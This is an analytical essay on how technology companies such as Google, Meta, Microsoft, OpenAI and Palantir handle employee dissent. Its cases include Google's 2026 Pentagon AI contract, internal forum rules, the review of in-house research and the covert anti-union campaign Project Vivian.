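"We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He cited earlier classified work on cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and veterans' healthcare, and said Google would support military uses in line with other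 major AI labs.

Those precedents were much narrower than a contract for any lawful purpose. Walker also repeated an argument from the Maven dispute, that governments can already use open-source AI on their own systems. That is true, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also wanted Google's model. His comparison with other labs was accurate for OpenAI and xAI but omitted Anthropic's refusal, at least in the passages the *Financial Times* published.

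The most important sentence in the memo may have been Walker's statement that AI tools are "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. It closely matched the contract's wording. But an employee who did not know the terms could reasonably have read it as a limit that Google would enforce, when it was closer to an opinion that the Pentagon could ignore. The memo was misleading because it did not mention that Google had no veto, a fact that would have changed a reasonable reader's mind.

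### Silence as a method

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher says that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating or had signed one. The closest it came was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Some colleagues had not heard of the protest letter either. Turner also says that Google never announced the contract internally, and that he learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal.

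Secrecy rules may have limited what managers could say about the work. But they can't explain why managers did not tell employees that the contract existed, because a Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg on the Tuesday that the company had amended its agreement with the Pentagon.

Such silence makes opposition harder. An announcement gives employees a text to examine, a date to organise around and an executive to question. Without one, objectors have to establish that a contract exists before they can argue about it. Colleagues who hear nothing may assume that the matter is small or that everyone else has accepted it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, said the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. "But it's all left very broad," she added.

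This evidence comes from opponents of the deal, one of them anonymous, and nobody has measured how many employees were unaware of a contract that newspapers around the world had reported. No document shows that Google's leaders planned the silence. The anonymous researcher suspected that leaders hoped people had moved on after the outcry over OpenAI, but caution by lawyers would look much the same to employees.

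OpenAI's openness brought scrutiny that Google mostly avoided. Because OpenAI published contract language, lawyers and employees could find gaps in it, and the company changed the wording within days. Google's agreement drew less debate, even though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, thought it "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Other companies might well conclude from the two cases that it's safer to say nothing.

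### 2018 and 2026 compared

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to staff | Employees found out five months after work began; town halls followed | All-hands hours before the public announcement; part of the contract published | No internal announcement, according to two opponents of the deal |
| Main claims | Small contract, non-offensive use, open-source software | Shared red lines, strong safeguards, the government decides, a rushed rollout | Proud record of defence work, same approach as rivals, two uses "not appropriate" |
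| Signatures | Nearly 5,000 | Part of a joint letter with Google staff that drew 900 to 1,000 | More than 600 on the day of signing; about 1,000 a week later, by one researcher's estimate |
| Resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | At least one senior employee | At least three named employees, and others who spoke to the BBC |
| Outcome | Google let the contract expire and published AI principles | OpenAI amended the contract and kept it | Google kept the contract |

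The three named employees who left Google are Turner, Liguori and René Mayrhofer, the Android security director whose resignation became public in June. Their aims differed. Turner wanted Google to sell to the military under enforceable limits, and drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules to show how. Liguori objected to Google's work for both the Israeli military and the Pentagon, and told colleagues in her resignation letter to "stay human", as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

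After the signing, opponents who stayed asked instead for more transparency and better oversight of military uses. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). On 12 November, two unions asked a government arbitration body to allow a ballot that could cover about 1,000 staff. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

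### Why the protests achieved less

Several things besides management's messages had changed since 2018. Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for workers' weaker position, and said companies now think AI may replace engineers. She added that Google had closed many of the internal forums staff once used to organise. The DeepMind researcher also thought automation had made pushback harder by reducing headcounts across the industry.

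This explanation fits ordinary engineers better than leading researchers. Turner assumed from the start that Google would not care if 100 engineers quit but might care if ten irreplaceable ones did, and he put most of his effort into persuading Dean. That plan failed too. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner found no sign that he had threatened to leave, so the failure is weak evidence about how much power such a person had. At OpenAI, employees could still win some disputes. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages about a separate disagreement.

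The terms rivals had agreed with the Pentagon probably mattered more. In 2018 a Google engineer who disliked military work could join another leading lab, and Google could hope that withdrawing from such work would make it look better than its competitors. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements covering eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic was the only leading American lab that had held out, and the government was trying to make an example of it.

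That punishment gave Google another reason to sign. A supply-chain designation threatens a company's sales to every defence contractor, and Google had more to lose than in 2018. It had won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract and supplied its Gemini model to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. Turner quotes a judge who called Anthropic's designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But the threat was serious, because in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

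The Maven protest may have made Google's management less willing to yield to employees. The *New York Times* reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given way to employees in 2018, and that the brief signed by Dean and others had added to their worries. Such doubts would give Google a commercial reason to show the Pentagon that staff can no longer reverse a contract.

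These pressures explain why both companies signed, but not why OpenAI changed its terms and Google didn't, since both dealt with the same government and hired from the same pool of researchers. OpenAI had told its staff and the public more, but it also had millions of consumers who could switch to Claude, and it signed first, on the day the government punished Anthropic. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from Google's silence.

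### Who should decide

Governments and executives have a good claim to make these decisions. Voters who dislike what the military does can change the government, but they cannot remove Google's engineers. Defence officials told Axios that they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. They feared Anthropic might raise questions about a deployment at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied. The Pentagon also said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

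Executives can add that they see the whole contract and are responsible for the company's survival. The 600 people who signed the April letter were a small minority, and colleagues who support defence work rarely write open letters. Employees who can't accept the decision are free to leave, as several did.

The dissenters' best reply is that "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not caught up with the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI assemble it into what amounts to mass surveillance. The signatories of the February letter wanted their employers to hold to two limits that the Pentagon said it had no wish to cross, and were not asking to approve operations themselves.

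Even if the decision belongs to executives, they can still tell staff what they have signed. Employees also know things that generals and ministers do not. One researcher told the Financial Times that Google's technical experts were especially worried because they knew the models' limitations. Altman said on 3 March that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise about the technology but did not want its opinion of particular military actions. That division is sensible in principle but hard to apply when an engineer thinks a model is too unreliable to help choose targets. The engineer is both reporting a technical fault and objecting to a military use, and may not know which way managers will take it.

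## Chatbots, internal forums and research review

Executives respond to disputes with memos and meetings. Companies also influence what employees see and say from day to day by giving them ready-made answers, setting rules for internal forums, and reviewing their research before release. These methods apply to different material and fail in different ways.

| Method | Input | Process | Output | Where it can fail |
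|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted answers | Executives' earlier statements | Public relations staff or managers condense them into short replies | Employees who can repeat the company's position | The replies leave out whatever the executives left out |
| Forum rules | Employees' posts, emails and votes | Moderators and software remove, delay or hide some of them | A partial view of what colleagues think | Rules against abuse or distraction also catch warnings |
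| Research review | A proposed study or draft paper | Lawyers, policy staff and public relations staff ask for changes | A paper the company is willing to publish | Reviewers change a sound finding because it is embarrassing |

### Answers for friends and relatives

In 2019 some Facebook employees told their managers they were worried about hard questions from their families over the holidays, such as whether the company was destroying democracy. Just before Thanksgiving, Facebook gave them a chatbot called Liam Bot, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted in beSpacific's *Facebook Gives Workers a Chatbot to Appease That Prying Uncle*. The public relations department wrote the bot's answers from executives' public statements.

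If a relative asked about hate speech, the bot told the employee to say that Facebook consulted experts, had hired more moderators, was working on AI to spot it, and thought regulation was important. It also suggested citing statistics from a company report. The bot linked to blog posts and press statements, and could explain how to reset a password (Ardill, 2019, *Facebook’s new ‘Liam Bot’ is guiding employees on responses to ‘difficult questions’*).

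Facebook said that employees regularly asked for this kind of information and that it had begun testing the bot in the spring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook creates a chatbot to help employees deal with criticism* (2019). It had previously emailed staff similar guidance, as Adams explains in *Facebook Creates ‘Liam Bot’ to Help Staff Answer Tricky Questions*, so the chatbot mainly changed how Facebook delivered it.

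Liam Bot was open persuasion, since staff knew that the answers were the company's, but the content of those answers was weak. The four points on hate speech describe Facebook's efforts and opinions, but a sceptical relative would want to know how much hate speech people still saw. If an executive dodges that question at an all-hands meeting, everyone there can tell, whereas only the employee who asked sees a chatbot's evasive answer.

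Palantir, a data-analysis company, prepared similar material in 2025, though without a chatbot. It had expanded its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations, and was helping it find people to deport. Leaders wrote lists of questions and answers that staff could send to friends or family, according to 404 Media's *Leaked*, and offered concerned employees discussion groups on ethics.

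Palantir also explained the work on an internal wiki page, which 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reproduces. The page lists three projects: choosing whom to target, tracking people who leave voluntarily, and planning the logistics of detention and removal. Palantir argues there that better data would make enforcement more accurate and help agencies avoid duplicate or disproportionate actions. It also tells staff that "there will be failures in the removal operations process", that it cannot address many of the risks, and that a company that accepts the work has to accept some of these risks.

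The page is much franker than Liam Bot's replies. Employees who read it learned what the software was for and that it could contribute to harm, which is more than Google told most of its staff about Maven in 2017. But Palantir doesn't state on the page any condition under which it would stop. Its promise to protect civil liberties "to the greatest extent possible" is too vague for anyone to tell when the company has broken it. Laura Rivera, a lawyer at Just Futures Law, said that the page's language about fair treatment "inverts the reality", citing the deportation of a man whom courts had allowed to stay. Palantir said it valued internal debate and hoped the leaked page showed how carefully it considered sensitive work.

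In December 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that some employees still had concerns after the explanation. Some had discussed whether Palantir should end the contract if ICE's use of the technology became extrajudicial or violated the company's civil liberties principles. The wiki page had not specified any conditions for ending the contract.

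Facebook's parent company, Meta, may introduce a more ambitious chatbot. In April 2026 four people told the *Financial Times* that Meta was building a photorealistic AI version of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to talk to employees. Developers were training it on his mannerisms, public statements and thinking about strategy, according to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). The project was at an early stage, and one person said it was meant to help staff feel more connected to Zuckerberg. The report does not suggest that Meta designed it to defend contested products.

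An AI version of Zuckerberg could easily end up answering safety questions, because employees would ask it about whatever worried them. Public relations staff wrote Liam Bot's replies in advance, but a language model composes new ones and might state a policy that no executive had approved. eWeek's *Meta’s Reported AI Zuckerberg Bot Would Let Staff Talk to the CEO* points out that staff might struggle to tell what counts as official direction. An engineer who asks whether a known fault is serious enough to delay a launch, and is told in Zuckerberg's voice that it isn't, may not pursue the question.

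### Google's forums after 2018

Google's staff used its internal forums to spread the news about Maven, but some also used them to harass each other. In 2017 an engineer, James Damore, posted a memo arguing that women were less suited to engineering, and the resulting feud became public. Another former employee complained of "a lot of bullying" over political views. The company told Business Insider that its old procedures were inadequate for a workforce of more than 100,000. HR Dive reported that Google also said employees wanted clearer rules after "a year of increased incivility".

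In guidelines published on 23 August 2019, Google told staff not to spend the working day on "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story". Morris (2019) reported in *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* that employees were free, in principle, to "respectfully question and debate the company's activities". But they had to "speak with good information", and Google warned them not to assume they had the full story or make misleading statements that could undermine trust in its products.

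A rule against false statements is reasonable, but the demand for good information is harder on people who object to a secret project, because management has most of the information. The employee who first posted about Maven could not have known what the sales team's emails said. Early safety warnings have the same difficulty. Someone who notices a strange test result usually cannot explain it yet, so a strict demand for good information would require them to have the results of an investigation before asking for one.

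Google also introduced a one-click tool for reporting posts and a team to support the volunteers who moderated its thousands of email lists. Reports were private but not anonymous, according to Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics*. The company set no fixed penalties and decided each case separately. This left room for judgement, but employees could not know in advance how they might be punished for a badly received post, and Reason's account of a just culture depends on people knowing this.

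In November 2019 Pichai cut the TGIF all-hands meeting from weekly to monthly and limited it to product and business strategy. In an email reported by NDTV, he told staff there was a "coordinated effort" to share the discussions outside the company after every meeting. He said this had damaged TGIF as "a forum for candid conversations" (Fox Business, *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*). Executives do speak less freely when they expect to read their words in the press, but the change also removed about 40 chances a year for staff to question leaders in front of everyone, which the Maven organisers had relied on.

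Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, thinks Google wanted to make organising harder. She told Beatrice Nolan, a reporter at *Fortune*, that the company learnt from Maven to "crack down on internal communication", and that it shut many mailing lists and the internal social network. The closures did follow Maven, but she offered no document showing that Maven caused them, and she had left Google before the later changes.

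The social network may have closed for a more ordinary reason. She may have meant Currents, which replaced Google+ in workplaces in 2019 and which Google closed for its business customers as well as its own staff. Google (2023) said it wanted community features that worked better with the rest of its office software, and ITPro's *Google to kill off Currents in favour of a more integrated Workspace* lists the features Google planned to add to a replacement. Google is unlikely to have dropped a product it sold to other companies just to hinder its own organisers. That explanation does not cover the mailing lists, and Google did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment.

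### Banned topics at Meta

In December 2022 Meta's head of people, Lori Goler, announced "community engagement expectations" that barred staff from discussing abortion, vaccine efficacy, gun rights, elections, political movements and pending legislation at work. She said these topics had proved very disruptive and acknowledged the "trade-off" that Meta would no longer allow every type of expression (Robison, 2022, *Meta bans staff from discussing 'very disruptive' topics including abortion, gun rights*). Employees could still discuss them if their job required it, or on their own social media accounts.

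Most items on the list have little to do with product safety, but pending legislation can be relevant to it. Read literally, the rule would stop an engineer who works on recommendations from discussing a child-safety bill with colleagues unless the bill was part of the engineer's job. People outside the legal department are often the ones who know whether a proposed safeguard would work.

In January 2025 moderators applied the rules to criticism of Meta's leadership. Zuckerberg had announced that Dana White, who runs the mixed martial arts company UFC, would join the board. Some employees posted jokes and congratulations, while others objected, citing a video of White slapping his wife. Moderators deleted several of the critical posts, and some that asked why those posts had been removed, according to 404 Media's *Facebook Deletes Internal Employee Criticism of New Board Member Dana White*.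 One moderator explained that "insulting, criticizing, or antagonizing" colleagues or board members broke the rules.

That wording treats criticism and insults alike. A ban on abuse alone would have allowed one employee's comment that Meta must have looked into White and concluded that his conduct was fine, which is a complaint about the company's governance. Meta replied that it had left some critical posts up (HR Brew, 2025), but employees could not have predicted from the rule which criticism would be allowed.

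Individual cases are harder to judge. Saima Akhter, a data scientist, said that Meta investigated her and locked her out of its systems for two months after she raised concerns about the war in Gaza, according to Fortune (2024). She later returned to work. Employees also formed a group called CEE Watch to track removed posts, according to TelecomLive's *Facebook parent Meta's rules*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Its members were rebuilding some of the information that moderators had deleted.

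### Blocked words at Microsoft

Microsoft employees noticed on 21 May 2025 that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "genocide" or "apartheid" were arriving hours late or not at all. Test messages that staff shared with The Intercept (2025) showed that emails containing "Palestinian", deliberate misspellings or "Israel" went through. Protesters were disrupting the company's developer conference that week to demand that Microsoft stop supplying the Israeli military.

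Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that the company had acted to reduce political emails. He said that people had sent them to tens of thousands of colleagues over the previous few days, and that employees who wanted political discussion had a separate forum. Windows Central's *Microsoft blocks employees from sending emails that mention “Palestine” or “Gaza”* described the block as temporary. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of censorship and retaliation (Nolan, 2025, *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’ after employees discovered messages mentioning ‘Palestine’*).

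Shaw's reason justifies a limit on mass emails, but the filter screened for particular words. The Intercept found that it also caught messages to small numbers of people. A cap on the number of recipients would have limited mass emails without singling out one subject. The protesters would also have disputed that their emails, which were about Microsoft's own contracts, were unrelated to work.

The filter could have interfered with reports of harm. Earlier that month, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. An engineer who had such evidence would have struggled to describe it without writing "Gaza". Nobody has shown that the filter delayed such a report. But by August, *Microsoft allegedly asked FBI to track Gaza protests by employees* (Day and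 Ford, 2025) had reported that Microsoft flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza", which might make a cautious employee hesitate to send one.

### How losing a forum hides agreement

Closing a forum can create pluralistic ignorance even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers in teams of ten, and four people in each team privately doubt that a product is safe. On a company-wide forum, a critical post could collect 400 votes, and every doubter would see how many colleagues agreed.

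After the forum closes, the doubters can find out about each other only in team meetings. If each has a one-in-ten chance of speaking up there, the chance that a doubter hears nothing from the other three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That share of the doubters would have no sign that anyone agrees with them, although all 400 still hold the same view. Some who might have spoken up if they knew others agreed will keep quiet, which makes the doubt even harder to see.

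Google's staff had an unusually good way to avoid this. Memegen, an internal message board that two engineers created in 2010, let employees post captioned pictures and vote on them. During all-hands meetings, employees used it to comment on executives' answers in real time, creating an informal poll. Christopher Fong, a former manager, said people wrote what they were "thinking, but embarrassed or afraid to say".

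In 2024 Google decided to remove the thumbs-down button and each post's popularity figures from its employee message board. Complaints to the board's moderators had risen sharply in late 2023, as staff argued about the war in Gaza. The moderators considered coordinated down-votes a "bullying tactic". Google said employees had told it that down-votes made them feel bad and that the figures made the board too competitive, according to WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud Over War*. The rules still allowed posts that mocked the company or its policies.

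The two changes probably affect dissent in opposite ways. Removing down-votes protects a minority from an organised majority, because down-votes pushed unpopular posts out of sight. But removing the popularity figures hides how many people agree with a post, which is the information that counters pluralistic ignorance. More than 8,000 employees liked a post predicting that the changes would kill Memegen, "which is, of course, the point". The new design would have hidden that number from the post's readers.

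Votes on a message board are a poor measure of staff opinion. Only people who use the board take part, and a determined group can make itself look larger than it is. A company that wants to end the fighting without hiding what staff think could run regular anonymous surveys and show them the full results.

### Research on a company's own products

Employees also learn about their products from colleagues who study them. Google's normal checks on research papers looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report. These subjects included bias in Google's services, facial analysis, self-driving vehicles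 and systems that recommend content. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

A company has good reasons for some review, because it pays for the research, owns the secrets in it and can have a careless sentence about the law used against it in a lawsuit. In an ordinary quality review, reviewers check whether a claim is true, whether the evidence supports it and whether the paper reveals anything confidential. They change a finding if their edits lead readers to a different conclusion without new evidence or a better argument. A useful check is whether they are as strict with flattering results as with damaging ones.

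Reuters described three Google papers that changed under review, some more seriously than others. One showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the authors kept this finding but removed a discussion of how it might break copyright or European privacy law. There was a case for the cut, because computer scientists are not the best judges of European law, but it also suited Google.

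In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to, according to one source. The published version still mentioned a step to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader could infer that the product made errors, though the wording was less direct.

The third paper, on recommendation systems such as YouTube's, comes closest to a changed finding. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. In the published paper, they wrote that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed all references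 to Google products. Both statements can be true, since a recommendation system can do good or harm depending on its design. But the final version would have given readers a different impression of the risk than the draft.

A researcher who has exchanged 100 emails over light edits may choose a safer subject next time, even though no reviewer rejected the paper. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, said that blocking appropriate research on grounds other than high-quality peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice-president, had said earlier that month that Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process, because too many checks "can become cumbersome". He counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.

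### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Dean was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who led Google's 12-person AI ethics team with Mitchell. Gebru had worked on a paper arguing that AI systems that mimic human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google says she resigned and that it accepted her resignation and sped it up. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

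Dean objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. Academic reviewers often make this complaint, and they usually ask authors to add the missing work. If Gebru's account of the order is right, Google responded to a fixable omission by trying to stop publication. Dean's criticism may still have been fair, even if that response was excessive.

Colleagues had not witnessed the exchanges between Gebru and her managers, but they knew that a prominent critic of the technology was gone. Those who believed her account had reason to fear that an unwelcome paper could end a career, whatever Google had intended.

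### Child safety at Meta and economics at OpenAI

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into harm to children in virtual reality and that its lawyers had interfered with the work. Meta rejected the allegations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since 2022. That figure shows that Meta allowed research on the subject, but not whether lawyers changed the questions or the results. Interference before a study begins is especially hard to prove because there is no earlier draft to compare.

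A similar complaint came out of OpenAI that autumn. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September and wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, *WIRED* reported this from unnamed sources and said that at least one other team member had left. The sources claimed that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. OpenAI denied suppressing such work.

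The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Google, where Reuters could compare drafts with published papers. Nobody has produced an OpenAI paper with an altered conclusion. The clearest concern is about who supervised the work. The chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a specialist in damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Economists working under Chatterji might drop an awkward question without being told to, because they know what Lehane's job is.

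The team had previously belonged to a group that Miles Brundage led, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for highly capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, written when he left in October 2024, Brundage said that OpenAI's publishing constraints had "become too much" for him. He added that some constraints were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. He attributed the problem to the company's high profile, which meant that people examined its publications from many angles. His account suggests that review can become too restrictive for researchers even if nobody intends to hide bad news.

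OpenAI's economists have since described their work in *The “How” and “Why”*. They list layoffs, disruption and the distribution of economic power among their subjects, and say their role is to "measure and inform, but not overclaim". OpenAI also supports outside researchers through a programme that it describes as independent inquiry. Both are reasonable answers to the charge that the company avoids the subject. But Cunningham complained about what happens to the results, and OpenAI could answer that by letting the economists publish without approval from the executives who manage its reputation.

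## The Google walkout and the covert campaign against unions

Five months after Google told staff it would drop Project Maven, they protested again, this time about how the company treated employees. In late October 2018, the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, $90 million when he left. Google had investigated a sexual misconduct complaint against him and found it credible. Rubin's lawyer called the allegations "demonstrably false".

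Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, thought the executives' response at an all-hands meeting was "flimsy" and said it made people ready to go further, according to CNN's *One year after the Google walkout, key organizers reflect on the risk*. She was familiar with this kind of communication because one of her first jobs at Google had been writing cheerful announcements for TGIF. The day after the report appeared, she started an email group for angry colleagues, which led to a worldwide walkout within a week.

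More than 20,000 people in 50 cities walked out on 1 November, according to the organisers. Segarra (2018), in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*, put this at about 20% of Google's employees. The share was probably lower, because the organisers also counted contractors. Even so, roughly four times as many people walked out as had signed the Maven petition. The cause affected far more of them personally, and joining was low-risk because management had approved the protest in advance.

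### Support, then partial concessions

Before the walkout, Pichai wrote to staff that he understood their anger and shared it. He promised that managers would know about the protest and participants would have the support they needed. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, walked out with them. A week later, Pichai sent a memo of commitments, which Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies* reproduces. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared the demands with Google's responses. One demand concerned forced arbitration, which requires employees to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

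| Demand | Google's response |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration for everyone, including contractors | Optional for sexual harassment and assault claims at first, then for all claims by full-time employees from February 2019 |
| Let employees bring a colleague to meetings with human resources | Agreed, but each colleague could do this only twice a year |
| Publish data on pay gaps | Restated its diversity goals, with no response on pay data |
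| Publish a report on harassment cases | An internal report on substantiated complaints |
| Create a safe, anonymous reporting process for all workers | A specialist team, published policies and a review of reporting channels; suppliers handle contractors' complaints |
| Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive, and put an employee on the board | No change to the officer's role, and no response on the board seat |

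Most of the concessions improved how Google handled individual complaints, but none gave staff a formal share in its decisions. Google made the wider change on arbitration after employees had campaigned for months, and a week before some of them were due to lobby in Washington.

Google was less supportive of organising when it dealt with regulators. In November 2018 it asked the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the law on unions and collective protest, to overturn a 2014 precedent. That precedent stopped companies from punishing employees for using work email to circulate petitions or plan walkouts, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Google had made the same request in May 2017, so the walkout did not prompt it. Employees learned of the filings only in January 2019, and Stapleton said the news was "really disconcerting" after the goodwill of November.

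### Two organisers allege retaliation

In April 2019 Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, the researcher who had also organised against Maven, accused Google of punishing them. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes their internal letter. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half her team. She said that when she complained, her manager began to ignore her and she was told to take medical leave, although she wasn't ill. Google restored her work after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker said she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics to stay at Google.

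A Google spokesperson said "There has been no retaliation here" and added that the company regularly reorganises teams. Its employee relations staff investigated both complaints and found no evidence of retaliation. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Google was investigating itself and restoring Stapleton's job could have been an admission of wrongdoing or a way to avoid a lawsuit. Both women left later that year with severance pay.

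About 10,000 employees watched a town hall on retaliation that the two women led, live or recorded, according to an internal posting described by Fortune (2019). Viewers heard that two prominent organisers believed they had been punished for speaking up. That could frighten employees whether or not the accusation was true, although some may have become more willing to organise.

### Project Vivian

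From late 2018 to early 2020, Google ran a confidential campaign called Project Vivian to discourage its employees from unionising. Michael Pfyl, Google's director of employment law, described the aim as "to engage employees more positively and convince them that unions suck". Vivian is the best documented covert persuasion campaign at a technology company, but the public has seen only the passages of its documents that a labour board judge quoted or summarised.

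Google hired IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers defeat union drives. Vice's *Google Had Secret Project to ‘Convince’ Employees ‘That Unions Suck’* reports that most of the people who chose the firm were not lawyers, and that they included the human resources director, Kara Silverstein, and the vice-president for employee engagement, Danielle Brown. The judge found that Google had hired the firm to provide anti-union messages, and ways to amplify them, tailored to its workforce. Before a union election elsewhere, IRI had compiled a file on workers' personalities, finances and health. The published passages do not show that it did the same at Google.

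One of Google's lawyers proposed finding a "respected voice" to write a newspaper article about what a unionised technology company would look like, advising employees of Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Google against unionising. Silverstein liked the idea but wanted "no fingerprints" and nothing specific to Google. IRI later supplied a draft. If a newspaper had published it on those terms, the article would have misled readers even if every argument was sound, because they would have mistaken an employer's case for an independent opinion.

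The files also included campaign materials to distribute to employees and training for managers on how to argue against unions with the people they supervised. An employee can ignore a newspaper article more easily than an argument from the person who writes their performance review. The manager may only want to persuade, but the employee has to guess how disagreeing might affect their job.

Google also received updates on how employees and "various reports" viewed the campaign. Most companies survey their staff, and knowing what worries them can lead to better decisions, but in a covert campaign the same information helps management adjust a message whose source employees do not know. The judge mentioned discussions of employees' opposition to forced arbitration, one of the main grievances behind the walkout.

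It is unclear how much of this reached employees. Google said it decided in 2019 "not to use the materials or ideas explored during this engagement". The updates on how employees saw the campaign suggest that employees had noticed something, but they may have been reacting to the discovery by staff in 2019 that Google had hired IRI. The lack of a company-wide union election does not show that Vivian worked either. Median pay at Google was almost $200,000, and two employees who knew about the organising talks said there was not enough support for a union drive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019). In January 2021 employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union anyway, without an election or recognition from Google.

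### How the documents surfaced

The documents came to light through a case about Google's firing, in late 2019, of several engineers who had been active in workplace protests. Three of them, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, had campaigned against work for Customs and Border Protection, the American border agency. A fourth, Kathryn Spiers, had written a pop-up message to tell colleagues who visited IRI's website or Google's community guidelines that they had a right to take part in "protected concerted activities".

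The engineers filed charges with the labour board and demanded Google's papers on IRI. Google identified 1,507 relevant documents but withheld them under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. IRI had sent some of its materials to Google's outside lawyers, who forwarded them to the company. Judge Paul Bogas called this a "disingenuous" effort to "conjure a privilege", according to Proskauer's *Google's Union Campaign Strategy Documents Not Privileged, NLRB Administrative Law Judge* (2021). A review of the first 80 documents found only nine privileged.

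On 7 January 2022 Bogas ruled on about 200 more documents and accepted the claim for only 20. Google had also argued that a possible union election amounted to litigation. Computer Weekly's *Google forced to release documents about anti-union campaign* reports that Bogas rejected this, saying the company could not spin an early organising effort into litigation "like straw spun into gold". He was ruling on what Google had to hand over and did not decide whether the campaign or the dismissals were illegal.

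Google said that the case had "nothing to do with unionization" and was about employees who broke security rules to get confidential information. Some of the engineers had looked through internal documents for evidence of border contracts. Duke argued that the question was whether Google enforced its "need to know" rule against everyone or mainly against activists. A company needs such a rule to protect customers' data, but when managers do not tell staff about a contested contract, searching internal documents may be the only way for staff to learn of it.

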